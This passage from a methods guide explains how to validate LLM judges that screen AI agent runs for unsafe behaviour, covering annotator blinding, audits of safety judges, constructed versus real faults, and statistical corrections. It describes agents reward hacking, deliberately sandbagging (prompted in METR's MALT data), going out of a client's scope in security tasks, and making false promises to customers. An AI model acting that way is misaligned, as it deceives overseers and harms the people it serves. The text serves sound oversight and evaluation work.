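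The estimate is still rough, because 2 errors in 40 are compatible with an error rate of 0.6% to 17%, or about 2 to 57 wrong unanimous verdicts among the 340. If the total matters, the tester should spend more of the reading time on the random sample.

### Hiding the judge's verdict and the intended label

A reader who knows what the judge decided, or what the trace's maker intended, is likely to look for evidence that supports it. The tester should therefore hide both from readers, along with the agent's identity. Each reader should also record a verdict before discussing the trace with anyone else.

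The readers need the policy, the user's request and the whole trace with its tool results, but not the category of edge case the maker had in mind. Someone who knows that a trace belongs to the category "skipped identity check" practically knows the intended label.

For the same reason, a reader should not rule on a clean parent and its edited version side by side. The contrast would draw attention to the edit. The tester can give the two versions to different people, or mix them in with other traces. Readers should compare which of two versions is worse as a separate task, after they have given their verdicts.

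### Two audits of safety judges

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated test of agent safety that uses 1,072 scenarios and simulated tools. GPT-5.4 generates the scenarios, plays a user who pressures the agent, and judges the completed runs. To check the judge, the researchers had four annotators, working in two fixed pairs, label 160 traces. Both members of a pair labelled every trace assigned to that pair, and they saw the risk category but not GPT-5.4's verdict.

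The two annotators agreed on 128 of the 160 traces (80.0%), and the judge matched 109 of those 128 (85.2%). If each annotator's label is counted separately, the judge matched 250 of 320 labels (78.1%). The 32 traces on which the annotators disagreed contribute 32 of those matches whatever the judge does, because it must match exactly one of two opposite verdicts. The other 218 matches come from the 109 traces on which the judge and both annotators agreed.

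The judge matched a person almost as often as two people matched each other, but this is not strong evidence that it is as reliable as a person. Its most likely errors are on the 19 traces where both annotators gave the opposite verdict. Its accuracy on the whole sample could be as low as 68% (109 of 160) or as high as 88% (141 of 160), depending on how somebody would settle the 32 traces on which the annotators disagreed.

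Jia and colleagues take the splits as a sign that borderline traces are ambiguous. Haste may also have contributed, since each annotator spent two hours on 80 traces, or about 90 seconds per trace if those hours covered all of them. If every trace has a right verdict, the 32 disagreements mean that the annotators were at most 90% accurate on average. Asking the annotators to explain their verdicts on the disputed traces would show how many splits came from the policy and how many from careless reading.

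*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents looking for security flaws stay within the limits a client sets, known as the scope. The scope might forbid an agent from changing data or entering other systems. In each task, the agent can reach its goal only by going out of scope. A program therefore catches any agent that submits the goal, and a judge based on Claude Sonnet 5 reads the other runs for less obvious violations.

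Five people reviewed each of 100 traces and marked every tool call they considered out of scope. All five agreed on whether there was a violation in 68 of the traces, and the judge gave the same verdict on 67 of those. It caught all 57 unanimous violations and cleared 10 of the 11 traces that everyone considered in scope. A judge that flagged every trace would also have matched 57 of the 68 verdicts, so matching 67 is less impressive than it looks.

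On the other 32 traces, the judge was much more likely to flag than to clear. It flagged all 17 that a majority of the annotators considered violations, and 8 of the 15 that a majority considered in scope. Its accuracy on all 100 traces therefore depends on how the tester turns five opinions into one label:

| Rule for calling a trace a violation | Violations under the rule | Judge's misses | Judge's false alarms | Accuracy |
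|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At least one person flags it** | 89 | 7 | 1 | 92% |
| **A majority flags it** | 74 | 0 | 9 | 91% |
| **All five flag it** | 57 | 0 | 26 | 74% |

Caldwell and colleagues had access to the traces while developing the judge, so these figures may be too favourable. They ran a second audit on new traces, all from runs that the program had not caught. One expert labelled 50 that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had cleared, without seeing the verdicts. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations among the cleared traces.

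Sampling equal numbers makes false alarms easier to study, but the tester then has to weight the results. In this sample, the judge cleared 50 of the 64 in-scope traces, a specificity of 78%. In the full set of 1,213 runs, it flagged only 331 and cleared 882. If 28% of the flags are false alarms, there are about 93 false alarms in the full set. The weighted specificity is $882/(882+93)$, or 90.5%, the figure Caldwell and colleagues report.

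The reported recall of 100% is less certain. Finding no violations in 50 cleared traces is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 7% among cleared traces. At that rate, the judge would have missed about 63 violations in the full set, and its recall would be about 79%. The labels also come from a single expert, who might share a blind spot with the people who designed the tasks.

The two audits suggest a similar amount of human disagreement. Two people agreed 80% of the time in one audit, and all five people in the ScopeBench group agreed on 68% of the traces, but five people are less likely to be unanimous than two. Two randomly chosen members of that group would have agreed on between 81% and 87% of the traces.

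### Recording a split

A majority vote gives an ordinary label to a trace on which people disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025, since retitled) explains what this can hide. Most labelling tasks are "forced choice", where each person must pick one option even if several seem reasonable. The paper describes an alternative called a "response set", where each person marks every option they consider reasonable.

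Suppose ten people read the credentials trace. All ten think that either verdict is defensible, but seven pick "unsafe" to be cautious. On another trace, seven are certain that the agent broke a rule and three are certain that it didn't. Forced choice gives the same seven-to-three result for both. With response sets, all ten mark both verdicts on the first trace, but on the second, seven mark only "unsafe" and three mark only "safe". The first result suggests that the policy doesn't address the case, and the second suggests that people interpret the policy differently.

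Guerdan and colleagues separate three causes of variation in labels: real differences in how people interpret the item, mistakes, and the effect of having to choose. Ignoring mistakes, the share of people who pick "unsafe" under forced choice is

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \theta_U + f\,\theta_{SU},$$

where $\theta_U$ is the share who consider only "unsafe" reasonable, $\theta_{SU}$ is the share who consider both verdicts reasonable, and $f$ is the share of that second group who pick "unsafe" when they have to choose. On the credentials trace, $\theta_U$ is 0, $\theta_{SU}$ is 1 and $f$ is 0.7. A judge that ruled the trace safe would count as wrong under the majority label, although all ten people considered its verdict reasonable.

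Allowing for more than one reasonable rating can change which judge a tester prefers. Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial models to rate the toxicity of online comments. With the usual validation methods, they selected a judge that performed up to 34% worse than the one they selected when they allowed for more than one reasonable rating. The result comes from an early version of the paper, and it may not carry over to traces because it concerns short comments.

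Response sets are easy to add to a review of traces. The reader marks "safe", "unsafe" or both, names the policy clause they relied on, and notes any fact the trace leaves out. If the tester also needs a single verdict, the reader can give one separately. The tester should keep every reader's answers, because nobody can recover them from a majority label.

A person may also mark both verdicts to avoid reading a long trace carefully. Requiring a reason and including a few traces with obvious verdicts make this less tempting.

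### When disagreement points to the policy

Disagreement sometimes points to a problem in the rules more than in the people or judges applying them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tests the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. The researchers gave five OpenAI models difficult scenarios and checked the answers against OpenAI's document. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common in the scenarios where the models' answers differed most, and the paper attributes these violations to direct conflicts between the document's principles.

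The researchers also asked three leading models to judge whether answers complied with the document. The models agreed only moderately, and their explanations showed that they interpreted some of the principles and wording differently. In other scenarios, very different answers all passed because the document was not detailed enough to rank them. The study was about chatbot answers, but a judge of traces has the same difficulty when it applies a vague policy.

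The explanations are therefore worth reading when judges split. If one judge missed a step in the trace, the split comes from that judge's mistake. If both describe the same events but cite different clauses, or read the same clause differently, the problem may be in the policy. In the shared drive example, one judge might count opening the credentials file as "using" the credentials and another might not. The company would then know that it needs to define the word.

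Disagreement between judges is only a reason to review a trace, and people still have to decide whether it is ambiguous. Agreement doesn't prove that the policy is clear, because models with similar training may fill a gap in the policy the same way, for example by treating any contact with passwords as unsafe.

### Four outcomes for a trace

After people have read a trace, the tester can decide its status by asking whether the events make sense, whether the readers agree, and, if they don't, what caused the disagreement. There are four possible outcomes.

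| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled** | The readers agree on the verdict and on the rule behind it | The refund agent pays without the identity check that the policy requires |
| **Labelled under a clarified policy** | The policy is silent or unclear, and its owner adds a rule that settles the case | The company decides whether agents may open other teams' files |
| **Kept as ambiguous** | The trace makes sense, but informed people still defend both verdicts and the owner has not settled the matter | The agent's warning names the exposed accounts, which helps their owners and also any intruder |
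| **Discarded** | The trace is incoherent or lacks something that the test needs | A tool returns two addresses for the same hotel |

When two readers disagree because one made a mistake, the tester doesn't need a new rule. If one reader overlooked a tool result, the tester can point both to that step without suggesting a verdict and ask them to read it again. If they still disagree, a third reader can decide. The record should include the original answers, because a trace that careful people misread is probably hard for judges too.

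When the policy is unclear, its owner should clarify it without knowing what the judge ruled. Otherwise the company might write a rule that makes its own judge right. The tester then has to run the judge again with the new wording, because comparing a verdict given under the old policy with a label based on the new one would be unfair. The new rule may also change the right verdict on traces that already have labels, so somebody should reread any that it covers.

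Ambiguous traces should not count toward an accuracy score, but a tester can still run them repeatedly to measure how much a judge's verdicts vary, use them in pairs where people agree which version is worse, and try them under reworded policies.

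## Reporting constructed and canonical results together

In this invented audit, the tester at the shop with the refund agent has tested a judge for screening completed runs. The judge matched the human labels on 184 of 200 canonical traces, half of which were unsafe. The tester also made 60 faulty traces from 60 clean parents, and the judge flagged 48 of the faulty traces and 9 of the parents. Another 25 constructed traces have no labels because they show situations that the shop's policy doesn't cover.

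### What each source contributes

The canonical traces come from actual runs, so the judge's error rate on them can be used to estimate its error rate on similar runs. They reveal little about situations they don't include. Constructed traces can show how the judge responds to those situations, but the tester decided how many of each to make, so their totals can't be used to estimate how often the judge errs in ordinary use.

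Pooling all the traces with a known answer would give 184 + 48 + 51 = 283 correct verdicts on 320 traces, or 88%. This figure depends heavily on which traces the tester chose to construct. In 15 of the 60 faulty traces, the agent makes a false promise in its reply, and the judge flagged only 5 of these. It flagged 43 of the other 45. If the tester had made 100 more traces with false promises and the same judge had caught a third of them, the pooled accuracy would be about 75%. If the tester had instead made 100 more traces with the other faults and the judge had caught them at its current rate, it would be about 90%.

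The figure can't include the 25 open cases because they have no right verdicts to compare against. Counting them all as correct would give 89% and counting them all as errors would give 82%, but neither number would be meaningful.

If the shop knew how often each situation arises, it could weight the judge's error rate in each situation by that frequency. For example, if 1% of runs contained a false promise, the error rate on false promises would get a weight of 0.01. But this only works if the judge catches constructed false promises about as often as real ones.

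### Whether artificial faults stand in for real ones

Software testers have faced the same question. They often measure a set of tests by planting small artificial faults, called mutants, in a program and counting how many the tests detect. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs, and about 230,000 generated mutants. For each real fault, the researchers took a set of tests that missed it, added a test that exposed it, and checked whether the larger set also detected more mutants.

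It did for 73% of the real faults. Just and colleagues examined the other 95 by hand and concluded that better rules for making mutants could cover 32 of them. They found no suitable rule for the remaining 63, which were more than a sixth of all the real faults. They also found that tests that detected more mutants tended to detect more real faults, even after accounting for how much of the program the tests ran.

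Planting faults in traces to test a judge is like planting faults in software to check its tests. By analogy, a judge that catches many constructed faults will probably catch more real ones than a judge that catches few, but some real failures will be unlike any fault the tester's program can insert. Mohammadi's support desk had seven such failures, all early stops that the judge missed.

Artificial faults can also be harder or easier to detect than real ones. An earlier software study, *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?*, found that mutants were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. *DataTrace* (2026) tests whether agents can find the cause of an error in a data system. GPT-5's first answer was right for 43% of injected faults and 70% of real incidents, compared with 19% and 45% for GPT-5-mini, and 11% and 10% for GPT-4o-mini.

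The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, which is consistent with the high rank correlation SANE found between its constructed tests and human-labelled summaries. However, three models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, and the real set has only ten incidents. The two sets also shared no fault types.

Traces with injected errors can resemble real failures without being equally hard to judge. *Aegis* (2025) used a language model to represent the meaning of each trace as a list of numbers, and found that traces with injected errors did not separate from real failure logs. But a skipped identity check hardly changes the overall meaning of a long trace, so two sets of traces could look alike by this measure even if a judge caught far more of the faults in one than in the other.

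METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 agent runs that includes both natural and prompted misbehaviour. METR, which evaluates AI models, built it to validate the judges that check its own test runs. It found 103 examples of reward hacking, where an agent exploits a task or its scoring in an unintended way, by searching existing runs. It found no severe natural examples of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. Of the 1,676 runs with a labelled behaviour, 1,505 are prompted.

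In the prompted runs, the agent often mentioned in its reasoning that the user had told it to sabotage the task, which made these runs easy to identify. METR had another model delete these mentions and edit the natural runs in the same way, so that signs of editing would not distinguish the prompted runs.

With thresholds set to flag 5% of benign runs, METR's best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The two groups differ in behaviour as well as in whether the runs were prompted, so the gap doesn't show that prompted runs are harder to judge. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that the natural ones are few and lack variety. It concludes that a high score on MALT is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks, and that label frequencies don't meaningfully estimate how often agents show each behaviour.

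Artificial faults were harder to detect than real ones in some studies and possibly easier in others, so no standard adjustment converts a detection rate on constructed traces into one for ordinary traffic. Error rates for ordinary traffic have to be measured on labelled traces of that traffic.

### Correcting a measured unsafe rate

A company that screens its runs usually wants to know what share of them are unsafe. It can't estimate that share from constructed traces, because whoever makes them decides how many are unsafe. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 transcripts of actual use. But when a judge counts the unsafe runs, its errors distort the result.

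Suppose a judge with 90% recall and 90% specificity evaluates 800 runs, of which 100 are unsafe. It flags 90 of the unsafe runs and 70 of the 700 safe ones. In total, it flags 160 runs, or 20%, although only 12.5% are unsafe.

To correct for this, let $\theta$ be the true share of unsafe runs, $p$ the share that the judge flags, $q_1$ its recall and $q_0$ its specificity. The flags are a mixture of correct ones and false alarms:

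$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

With $p = 0.20$ and $q_0 = q_1 = 0.90$, this is $0.10/0.80 = 0.125$, the true share. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model judges.

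*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a different correction, multiplying the flagged share by the judge's precision. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the unsafe runs the judge missed. Here the precision is 90/160, so the result would be 11.25%. Precision also changes with the share of unsafe runs, so a value measured on one set of runs may be wrong for another.

The corrected share is less certain than the raw one, because the tester has only estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$. If those estimates come from $m_0$ safe and $m_1$ unsafe labelled traces, and the judge has read $n$ new runs, the variance is approximately

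$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left(\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right).$$

With 100 labelled safe traces and 100 labelled unsafe ones, Lee and colleagues' 95% interval for the example runs from about 4% to 19%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity, because most of the runs are safe. Their rule for dividing the labels would give 160 safe traces and 40 unsafe ones, which narrows the interval from about 15 points to 13.

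The correction may not be the best use of people's time. If they instead labelled 200 random runs from the same traffic and found 25 unsafe, the interval would be about 8% to 18% without a judge. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison on a collection of chatbot answers, and none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. The formula is most useful when a company already has labelled traces and wants to apply them to new traffic.

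It is also unreliable when labels are scarce, as Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Their method uses the labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then estimates those rates and the share of failures together within the ranges. For example, if a judge caught 18 of 20 unsafe traces, the range for its recall would be about 78% to 94%. This allows some bias to reduce random error. In their tests, the method reduced mean squared error by up to 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike. A version that also grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

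### Why the error rates must come from representative traces

Lee and colleagues' formula works even if the share of unsafe traces differs between the labelled set and the new traffic. For example, a company whose runs are nearly all safe can use a labelled set that is half unsafe. But the formula assumes that the judge's chance of flagging an unsafe trace is the same in both sets, and so is its chance of flagging a safe one.

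Constructed traces can easily break this assumption. Suppose the tester measures specificity on safe traces designed to look alarming, and gets 80% instead of 90%. The corrected share in the example becomes $(0.20 + 0.80 - 1)/0.70 = 0$, so a company with 100 unsafe runs would report none.

Canonical examples can cause the opposite error if people chose them for their clarity. If the judge's specificity on such examples were 97%, the formula would give 19.5%, and the company would hardly correct for false alarms. The error rates should therefore come from a random sample of actual runs in which people label every trace. When unsafe runs are rare, people can read extra flagged runs and weight the results, as in the second ScopeBench audit.

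If the judge's error rates vary with something the tester can measure, such as trace length, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping the traces by that measure, correcting each group separately, and then combining the results. This requires enough labels in every group.

### Prediction-powered inference

A tester who can label a random sample of the current traffic has another option, called prediction-powered inference. It starts with the judge's average verdict on the unlabelled traces and adds a correction from the labelled ones. Let $j_U$ be the share of unlabelled traces that the judge flags, $j_L$ the share of labelled traces that it flags, and $h_L$ the share of labelled traces that people consider unsafe. The estimate is

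$$\hat\theta = j_U + (h_L - j_L).$$

If the judge flags 66 of 100 labelled traces and people consider 53 of them unsafe, the correction is −13 points.

Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) tried this in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* on 568 R-Judge traces, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge flagged 65.5% of the traces as unsafe, compared with 52.5% in the human labels. The correlation reported in GLIDE's *Case Study* of the same experiment implies that the judge caught about 92% of the unsafe traces but cleared only about 64% of the safe ones.

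Martinon and colleagues estimated the share of unsafe traces using only 100 of the labels, and repeated this 1,000 times with different labels each time. With labels alone, the 90% interval was 16.4 percentage points wide on average. Adding the judge's verdicts narrowed it to between 13.1 and 13.7 points, depending on the version of the method, and the intervals still contained the true share about as often as they should. Getting intervals that narrow without a judge would take 143 to 157 labels.

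That saving is useful but modest, and running the judge on more traces would add little. If the correlation between verdicts and labels is $\rho$, the basic method can multiply the effective number of labels by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$. The correlation here was 0.59, so 100 labels are equivalent to at most about 154. Doubling the effective number would require a correlation of at least 0.71.

The method requires the labelled and unlabelled traces to come from the same population, so constructed traces can't be used as the labelled set. Martinon and colleagues also recommend at least 50 labels for the usual intervals, and a resampling method when there are fewer.

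### The audit, line by line

The shop's report can begin with the Judge Card details, such as the model version, the settings and the missing verdicts. It should also include the prompt and the number of constructed traces the tester discarded. The results then go on separate lines.

| Measurement | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Canonical labels matched** | 184 of 200 (92%) | 87–95% |
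| **Unsafe canonical traces flagged** | 90 of 100 | 82–95% |
| **Safe canonical traces cleared** | 94 of 100 | 87–98% |
| **Jitter** | 3% | 1–6% |
| **Verdicts changed by harmless edits** | 6 of 40 (15%), an excess of 12 points | 3–27 points |
| **Paired discrimination, all faults** | 48 of 60 faulty traces and 9 of 60 parents flagged, +0.65 | +0.52 to +0.78 |
| **Paired discrimination, false promises** | 5 of 15 and 2 of 15, +0.20 | 0 to +0.40 |
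| **Paired discrimination, other faults** | 43 of 45 and 7 of 45, +0.80 | +0.67 to +0.93 |
| **Open cases on which two judges split** | 10 of 25 | None |
| **Split cases on which people were unanimous** | 6 of 10 | None |

To measure jitter, the tester ran the judge three times on each canonical trace. Nine of the 200 traces got a split verdict, so 18 of the 600 pairs of runs (3%) disagreed.

The harmless edits changed the field order and the style of the agent's replies in 40 of the canonical traces. If jitter were the only cause, six or more of the 40 verdicts would change only about one time in a thousand, so the judge is almost certainly sensitive to these edits. The size of the effect is much less clear, since the excess over jitter could be anywhere from 3 to 27 points.

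Paired discrimination is $(48-9)/60 = 0.65$. Its interval depends on how the verdicts pair up. Here the judge flagged only the faulty trace in 40 pairs and only the parent in one. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses the same measure on 637 pairs. That many pairs would narrow the shop's margin of error from 13 points to about 4. A larger test would be especially useful for the false promises, where 15 pairs are too few to rule out a discrimination of zero.

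The intervals for the constructed faults cover only chance variation from making a limited number of traces, not the possibility that real faults look different. The two lines on open cases have no interval because the tester picked those situations individually rather than sampling them.

People were unanimous on six of the ten open cases where the judges split. The tested judge gave the same verdict as they did on four of these, and the second judge did on the other two. Four out of six isn't the tested judge's accuracy rate, because people read only the traces on which the judges had split. The remaining four split cases go to the owner of the policy. Nobody has read the 15 cases on which the judges agreed, so the report should list them as unread, not as correct. They are few enough for people to read before the shop starts using the judge.

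### Which uses the results support

The shop can reasonably use this judge to choose which runs people read. Suppose 5% of its runs are unsafe and the canonical error rates hold in ordinary traffic. Out of 1,000 runs, the judge would flag about 45 of the 50 unsafe ones and 57 of the 950 safe ones, so reviewers would read about 102 runs instead of 1,000. They should also read a random sample of the runs that the judge clears, since it may miss unsafe runs in situations that the canonical traces don't include.

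The same figures are a reason not to let the judge block refunds on its own. More than half of the flagged runs would be safe, and each false alarm would delay a customer's refund.

The judge is also poor at catching the agent's false promises to customers. It flagged a third of the constructed ones, and some of those flags were probably unrelated to the promise, since it also flagged 2 of the 15 clean parents. Until the shop improves the prompt or finds another judge for this task, people will have to check the replies.

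The results support only a rough estimate of how many runs are unsafe. If the judge flagged 102 of 1,000 runs, the correction formula would give an estimate of 5%, with a 95% interval of 0% to 10%. The interval is wide mostly because only 100 of the labelled traces are safe. The shop could narrow it by labelling more safe runs, or it could label a random sample of its current runs and use prediction-powered inference.

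Comparing two versions of the refund agent would be risky too. If the new version writes its replies in a different style, the judge may flag more or fewer runs for that reason alone. The tester should first check which of the harmless edits changed the verdicts and in which direction. People could also label a sample of runs from both versions.

The open cases need policy decisions before anyone relies on the judge for them. Where the policy has no rule, the shop could send every such run to a person.

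### Keeping the test up to date

These results apply to one version of the judge, prompt and policy, so testers should store each verdict with all three versions, and each label with the version of the policy that people applied. Without that record, they can't tell whether a later disagreement comes from the judge or from a change in the policy.

The tester should also hold back part of the test. If the shop rewrites the prompt until the judge catches the 15 false promises, a high score on those 15 no longer shows that the judge can catch others. The held-back part should therefore include other false promises, and each clean parent should stay in the same part of the test as its edited versions. METR published 7,179 of MALT's 10,919 runs and kept the rest private, partly to have a held-out set and partly to keep its unpublished tasks from leaking.

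A new model, prompt or policy calls for a full retest. Providers can also change a model or the software that runs it without telling users, so the shop should rerun its canonical traces regularly and compare the verdicts with the earlier ones. If 3% of verdicts change between identical runs, about 6 of 200 would change by chance. Twelve or more would be unusual enough to justify rerunning the whole test.

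When the policy changes, the tester should check the expected relations between pairs as well as the labels. For example, if a new rule allows refunds without an identity check in some situations, some of the "faulty" traces would become acceptable.

Once people have settled an open case, it can join the labelled set, with a note that the trace is constructed and that people read it because judges disagreed. Later testers will then know not to use the trace to estimate error rates on ordinary traffic. If the shop added 60 such traces without marking them, and the judge was right on half, its measured accuracy would fall from 92% to 82% even though the judge hadn't changed.

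A report should record how each label was made as well as where the trace came from. METR's reviewers did not read 8,229 of the runs that METR presumes benign, and METR estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong. If a tester treated all of these runs as benign, even a flawless judge could appear to raise false alarms on about 6% of them, which is more than the 5% METR estimates it could handle. METR avoids this problem by reporting results only on the reviewed runs.

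Real failures that reviewers find in the shop's traffic should also go into the labelled set. Once it holds enough real false promises, the tester can compare the judge's catch rate on those with its catch rate on the constructed ones. Some of the real false promises need to come from the random sample of cleared runs, because flagged runs include none of the judge's misses.
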